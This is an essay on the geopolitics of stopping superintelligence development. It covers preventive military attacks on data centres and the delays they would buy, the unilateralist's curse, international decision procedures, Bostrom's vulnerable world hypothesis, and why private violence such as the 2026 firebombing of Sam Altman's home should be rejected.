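David Frelinger says in *AGI Rideout* (2026), a RAND podcast interview, that "self-induced fears about the consequences of AGI" make countries less predictable. His co-author Karl Mueller objects to treating AI as a contest that one country will inevitably win outright. If two rival governments both see AI this way, each has a reason to attack, even if they are wrong.

A government may also misjudge who it is competing with. Patell and Guest mention AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go, which plays better than any human. Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. China might therefore see an American company's commercial project as a government bid for dominance, even if Washington had little to do with it.

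### How much time an attack would buy

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how far attacks on chips and computing infrastructure would set back the United States or China in developing superintelligence. It assumes how much computing power a country needs to train a superintelligence, after allowing for better algorithms, and forecasts how much compute each country will have and how quickly that compute will help it improve its algorithms. China starts with about 14% of the world's AI compute, and the model assumes this share falls to 9% by the time of an attack. The model then removes some of a country's compute and calculates how much later that country reaches superintelligence.

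The estimated delay is roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the model never gives a delay of more than three years, however large the attack. There are three main reasons:

- Countries are adding chips so quickly that new ones soon replace those they lose.
- The victim's government can take over the surviving chips and give most of them to its leading developer. In some versions of the model, this cancels out nearly all the delay, and after a limited attack the developer can even end up with more compute than it had before.
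- The attack does not destroy what researchers have already learned, and better algorithms reduce the amount of compute they need.

An attacker could extend the delay by attacking again whenever its rival rebuilt. But that would be a continuing war against a nuclear power, and it would be much harder to end by negotiation.

Early attacks work best because the target has less compute in place and its AI is less advanced. But that is also when there is the least evidence that the project is dangerous. Fuhrmann and Kreps found the same pattern in attacks on nuclear programmes. By the time a government had good enough evidence to justify an attack, the attack would probably achieve much less.

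These estimates depend on several assumptions:

- The victim keeps building at the planned rate despite the attack. Private investors might well refuse to pay for data centres that could be bombed, in which case the delay would be longer unless the government paid instead.
- AI speeds up its own development. If it does so less than the model assumes, algorithms would improve more slowly and the victim would take longer to recover.
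- Better algorithms help equally at every scale of training, which nobody can yet check for models much larger than today's.
- The attack affects only compute. The model does not cover other ways to disrupt a project, such as hacking it or imposing sanctions on the whole country.

The figures are therefore rough, but the basic conclusion is believable. An attack could delay a determined country but probably could not stop it.

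A delay is worth much less than a permanent solution. In the earlier example, suppose the first state keeps half of the stake each year until its rival's breakthrough and 5% a year afterwards. Each year of delay is then worth 0.45, so an attack that delays the rival by three years is a mistake if the first state's losses exceed 1.35. A war that settled the dispute for good would be worth fighting for losses of up to 4.5.

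The delay might be more valuable to someone who fears loss of control, because alignment researchers could use the extra time. If they removed 10% of the remaining danger each year, a three-year delay would cut the danger by about 27%. If the danger from AI was 10% to begin with, the attack would improve the chance of survival only if its own risk of causing an equal catastrophe was below about 3%. If the danger was 50%, that risk would have to be below about 21%.

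However, three years gained by an attack would probably be worse for safety research than three ordinary years. The victim would have good reason to move its project into a protected military site and concentrate on systems that could defeat the attacker. Its researchers would be less free to share what they learned about alignment, and its government would be less willing to accept inspections. If the victim also cut corners to make up for lost time, the attack could increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

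Judging by the model, an attack by China would be much harder than one by the United States, because China would have more to destroy and its forces are less able to operate so far from home. An attack would also damage China's own chip supply, which depends heavily on American designs. If the United States then retaliated in kind, China could end up further behind than before.

### What Iran's attacks on data centres showed

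The only recent attacks on large commercial data centres took place during a war between Iran and the United States. In March 2026, Iran struck Amazon sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The attacks showed that a state may treat a private company's computers as a military target, and that even a country much weaker than the United States can reach some of them.

The Iranian strikes that damaged cloud services in the Gulf are poor evidence about a peacetime attack on an AI project, because the war had already begun and Iran hit nothing on American soil. They also don't show whether the estimated delays are accurate, because Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

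Companies and governments should consider the risk of war when they decide where to build data centres. A country that puts important data centres near a hostile neighbour gives that neighbour an easier way to attack it. MAIM requires data centres to stay vulnerable to rival great powers, but not to every country with missiles.

### Whether a promise could remove the reason to attack

If the underlying problem is that nobody believes a promise of restraint, the leading state could try to make its promise more credible. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. They see two main obstacles. The gains from breaking the promise could outweigh any ordinary penalty, and a government that is sincere today may change its mind or lose office.

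A public promise would not achieve much by itself. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States benefited, and other countries would have little power left to punish the United States. Patell and Guest therefore also look at measures that would make aggression difficult or impossible. For example, a developer could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how its models behave, or the government could change who may use its most powerful systems. They admit that some of the stronger measures depend on technology that does not exist yet.

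Even an imperfect promise can be useful. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to gain one, and whether it would use that advantage to destroy other countries. If the rival thought each of these had a 50% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, it would put the chance of disaster at 12.5%. In the earlier example, that would justify war only if the loss from fighting were less than about 1. If American assurances then halved the chance that the United States would use its advantage this way, the chance of disaster would fall to about 6%, and war would not be worthwhile however small the loss from fighting.

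An agreement to slow down would reassure the rival more directly. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that first decide how closely to supervise their own AI companies, then repeatedly choose whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that does not know what its own companies are doing cannot prove that it is complying. Fear of a catastrophe discourages some cheating, because the cheater would suffer too, but it does not stop a state that mainly wants to reach AGI first.

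Inspections also become less effective as AGI gets closer, because less time remains to punish cheating. RAND recommends that states agree early on penalties or rewards that would still apply after AGI arrives. It also suggests that a state could help its rival pay for better supervision, since the agreement depends on whichever country finds openness more burdensome. The United States might dislike helping China monitor Chinese AI companies, but doing so would cost far less than a war and would leave Washington better informed about what those companies were building.

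## Who may decide to act?

An attack on an AI project and an agreement to hold back both depend on somebody's judgement of how dangerous the project is. Several governments, many companies and an enormous number of private people could each make that judgement alone. Even if they all have good intentions, one of them may well misjudge the danger and act on that mistake.

### The unilateralist's curse

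Suppose an action would do more harm than good, and any one of five actors could take it alone. Each studies the evidence independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. It rises to 40% with ten actors and 64% with twenty. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

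Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead, and all of them have to live with the new climate. The most optimistic country has decided for everyone, though none of the twenty is selfish or unusually careless.

The unilateralist's curse would apply to a government considering sabotage of a foreign AI project if several others could do the same and had chosen not to. It would also apply to a company considering whether to train a dangerous system. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking the system was safe, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them built it. The curse therefore counts against letting one company decide to build such a system as much as against letting one government decide to attack it.

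Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They describe three ways to follow it:

- **Deliberate together.** In 1974 American microbiologists suspended some genetic engineering research until they could discuss its safety. They agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February.
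- **Allow for the curse.** An actor who cannot consult the others can ask what it would believe if it learned that all of them had decided against acting. In one example with four actors, each should hold back unless the benefits seem to exceed the harms by at least the size of a typical error.
- **Defer to a procedure.** Actors can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote.

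The United States and China would find it difficult to deliberate together, because sharing evidence about a secret project could expose the spies who found it. A government can allow for the unilateralist's curse without communicating with others, but it has to admit that its own analysts may be the ones who are wrong.

One objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most of his colleagues with access to them would probably have disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues admit history may not support their principle. They suggest that people may remember successes better than failures, and that earlier societies may have demanded so much conformity that a little more defiance did them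 good.

Israel's 2007 raid on the Syrian reactor is some evidence for the critics, since the United States had refused to bomb the reactor and the raid seems to have worked. But Syria had no nuclear weapons to respond with. One mistaken attack on a nuclear-armed country might do more harm than all the successful raids did good.

### When one actor can block everyone else

The curse also works in reverse when an action needs everybody's agreement. The most pessimistic actor then decides, and a useful action may never happen. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council veto as an example.

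The table compares three rules for a group of five governments. Each government has a 5% chance of wrongly supporting a harmful action and a 5% chance of wrongly opposing a necessary one.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful action goes ahead | Chance that a necessary action does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 23% | About 1 in 3 million |
| A majority must agree | About 0.1% | About 0.1% |
| All must agree | About 1 in 3 million | 23% |

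A majority vote looks far better than the alternatives only because the example assumes that the governments make their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same faulty intelligence and always made the same mistake, every figure in the table would be 5%. Governments also vote according to their interests. China would oppose a strike on a Chinese data centre even if its own experts thought the project was dangerous.

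Who may decide should depend on the action. It makes sense to require wide agreement for a military strike, because a mistaken one could start a nuclear war. A company should need nobody's permission to pause its own work. But any one developer can spoil an industry-wide pause by carrying on, which is a reason to require it by law rather than rely on promises.

A majority vote also requires deciding who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among only those able to act would leave out the people the action affects. It would also leave out anyone who chose not to develop the ability because they thought it unwise. A vote among the leading AI companies would have both faults, since people who consider the technology too dangerous to build tend not to run such companies.

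### Companies, governments, coalitions and the Security Council

| Who decides | What it has the best claim to stop | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Its own projects | Knows its systems best and can act at once | Loses money by stopping |
| A government | Projects on its own territory | Courts and voters can hold it to account | May want its own companies to win |
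| A coalition | Projects in countries that have agreed to its rules | Brings in more opinions | Outsiders may see it as a hostile alliance |
| The Security Council | Any threat to international peace | Has the clearest legal authority | Any of five countries can veto action |

One of the main objections to a pivotal act is that a company has no authority to stop its rivals by force, whatever it believes about them. Governments do have authority over companies in their own countries, and a government that misuses it may lose a court case or an election. If the American government bombed a data centre in another country, the people living nearby would have no such protection, since they could not vote in American elections.

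Acting as a coalition does not necessarily reduce errors. The United States had allies when it invaded Iraq in 2003, and they were also wrong about Iraq having weapons of mass destruction. A coalition has a much better claim to act against a member that consented to the rules in advance, as under MIRI's draft agreement, than against a country that never joined.

No state may use force against a distant danger on its own judgement, but the Security Council can authorise it. However, the United States and China lead the world in AI, and both have vetoes on the Council. The Council could therefore act against a project in a small country with no powerful allies, but not against the projects most likely to produce superintelligence.

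The Security Council veto may be less of a defect than it seems. The political scientist I. L. Claude compared it to "a fuse in an electrical circuit" because it stops the Council from acting when the great powers are in sharp conflict. Without it, the Council could vote for a war against a country with nuclear weapons.

### Holding attackers to account

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane wanted to allow some preventive attacks without leaving each state to judge its own case. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, propose the following procedure:

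1. A state that wants to attack makes a contract with a diverse group of other states and presents its evidence to the Security Council.
2. It agrees beforehand that an impartial body will examine the attack afterwards.
3. That body checks whether what each side said was accurate and whether the attack was proportionate.
4. If the attack was unjustified, the attackers face sanctions. If it was justified, the states that opposed it do.
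5. If the Council blocks the attack, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which has its own rules of accountability.

A powerful state might refuse to pay a penalty, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it could hand over assets in advance, as in the 1981 settlement of the Iran hostage crisis. A guilty state could also try to veto the findings. The Council could prevent this by agreeing at the start to treat votes on the investigation as procedural, since procedural votes need nine of its fifteen members and allow no veto.

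These rules might have helped in 2003. If the United States had stood to lose a large deposit if no weapons were found, it would have had a strong reason to recheck its intelligence. However, the rules do not answer McMahan's objection that a preventive attack kills people who have done no wrong, and *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) rejects the proposal on moral grounds.

The procedure would be much harder to apply to a leading AI project. China would veto a proposal to attack a Chinese data centre, so the attackers would turn to the coalition of democracies. China could not use the same route against an American project, because it is not a democracy and the coalition would consist largely of America's allies. China would probably see the coalition as a way to permit its rivals to attack, and the coalition's approval would not stop it from retaliating.

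An examination after the attack would also be less useful than in Iraq, where inspectors could search for weapons. Nobody could prove that a half-trained model in a ruined building would have escaped control, but inspectors could check narrower claims, such as how many chips the site had, what the developer was training and whether it had ignored failed safety tests. The attackers should therefore have to make such claims beforehand, not just assert that the project threatens humanity. Penalties for wrongly opposing an attack would not deter anyone in the worst case, because nobody would be left to impose them.

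The proposal seems more workable for export controls or sanctions. A government that wanted others to stop selling chips to a project could present its evidence, agree to a review after a year and promise compensation if the evidence proved false. A mistake would be expensive, but people could survive it and correct it.

Where a formal system is out of reach, transparency may help. Buchanan and Keohane, in *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime*, suggest that states should have proper procedures for approving drone strikes and justify each strike in public, while an ombudsperson investigates possible abuses. This could work for open action against AI projects but not for covert sabotage, since a state that explained each operation would be admitting to it.

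### The vulnerable world hypothesis

All these procedures assume that somebody knows about the dangerous project. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks what would happen if a technology became so destructive and so easy to use that governments could not find everyone who might misuse it. He imagines a world in which anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never do it, but a few among billions would.

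Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He points to three features of today's world. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes. They have no dependable way to cooperate when their vital interests conflict. And people have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

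If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, the only general protection would be much stronger global governance and what he calls preventive policing, which would catch people before they could carry out an attack. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output.

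Bostrom also argues that governments might have to build such a system before they knew they needed it, because it would take years to set up and a dangerous discovery could spread in days. They could keep its full powers on standby until an emergency, which is close to Barnett and Scher's reasoning about an off switch.

Preventing dangerous AI does not yet require anything like this, because training the most powerful models takes large data centres and governments can watch chips instead of people. But if the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take less than 10²² in a little over six years, and MIRI's draft requires no monitoring below that level. Governments would then have to watch much smaller computers, restrict research or accept that many people could build such a model. A halt that began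 with a few hundred data centres could gradually extend to far more of ordinary life.

One objection is that the surveillance may be as dangerous as the technology. Bostrom accepts that it could help a despot prevent rebellion, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never allow an alternative. He calls a surveillance system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", because somebody would only have to switch it on. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

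A small yearly risk of abuse adds up if the system is permanent. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody takes control of it and can never be removed. Over 50 years the total risk is about 40%. Keeping the total below 5% would require a yearly risk of about 0.1%, and nobody knows how to measure a risk that small.

Emergency powers have a similar problem. To enforce a sudden halt, a government might close data centres, search for hidden chips and forbid some research without waiting for the usual votes or court hearings. Wars normally end, and the reason for wartime powers ends with them, but the danger from superintelligence would last as long as somebody might build it. The officials with the extra powers would probably also advise on whether the danger had passed.

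Bostrom's best reply is that governments could design the surveillance system carefully in a calm period, for example by requiring several independent bodies to approve each use, whereas frightened officials might build a worse one during a crisis. This is a good argument for settling the rules early, but a weaker one for building the most intrusive parts early, because a later government could remove the safeguards and keep the cameras. For AI, it would be safer to confine emergency powers to large computing sites and have those powers expire after a few months unless a legislature renewed them.

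### Violence by private people

Someone who expects a catastrophe and thinks governments will not prevent it may feel entitled to use violence. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had published essays warning that AI could wipe out humanity, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, ABC7 San Francisco reported. Two days after the fire, somebody in a passing car apparently fired a shot at the house. Thubron's *Sam Altman's San Francisco home targeted by Molotov cocktail and gunfire* gives no motive for the shooting.

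Groups that want to stop AI development condemned the attack. PauseAI said that violence against anyone went against everything it stood for, and wished Altman and his family safety. It said the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years but had never been one of its activists. A moderator had warned him about one of the messages. Stop AI said it did not condone any violence, according to The Zambian Observer.

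People who think AI will probably kill everyone still have good reasons to reject private violence. The first is the risk of error. The unilateralist's curse is worst when almost anyone can act. If a million people feared AI and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly deciding that violence would help, about ten would decide to use it. A person acting alone also lacks secret intelligence and access to the company's evidence, and often has nobody to point out a mistake.

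Private attackers also have no authority to make the decision for everyone else. If a sincere belief that lives were at stake gave someone the right to attack AI developers, a person who believed that AI would soon cure ageing could claim the same right to attack people who campaign for a pause. Neither would have submitted their claim to a court, a vote or any other process that the victims could accept.

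Violence could also make a halt less likely. Campaigners need the support of voters and governments, and most people do not want to be associated with arson. After the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI had to explain that it had little to do with the suspect. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman called for a de-escalation of "the rhetoric and tactics", so the attack also drew attention to how critics of AI talk. Companies that fear for their employees' safety have a reason to become more secretive, which would make dangerous projects harder for outsiders to detect.

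There is also little reason to think an attack would work. Yudkowsky points out that if an attack ruined one company, the others would carry on. OpenAI slowed down later in 2026, but the fire in April was not among the reasons it gave.

Even a high estimate of the danger cannot justify an action that leaves people less safe. Private individuals can still refuse to work on dangerous systems, protest, campaign for laws or report what they have seen inside a company. A whistleblower who takes evidence to a regulator leaves the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

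PauseAI warns that if people with legitimate concerns have no peaceful way to express them, some are more likely to act alone. It presents its own petitions and public education campaigns as an alternative.
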